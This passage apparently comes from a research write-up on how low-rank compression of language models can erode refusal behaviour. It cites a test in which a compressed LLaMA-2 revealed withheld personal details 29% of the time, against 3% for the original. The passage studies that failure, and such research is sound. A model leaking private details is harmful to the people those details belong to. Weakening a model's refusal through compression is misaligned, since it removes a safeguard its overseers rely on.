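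They predict that compression harms refusal. If the refusal direction lies partly along the discarded singular directions, the compressed layer can't fully reproduce it. A privacy test is consistent with this, although it doesn't isolate the mechanism. Asante and colleagues gave the LLaMA-2 model personal details and examples of declining to reveal them, then asked for the details. The original model revealed them 3% of the time, compared with 29% for the version with plain compression to 50%.
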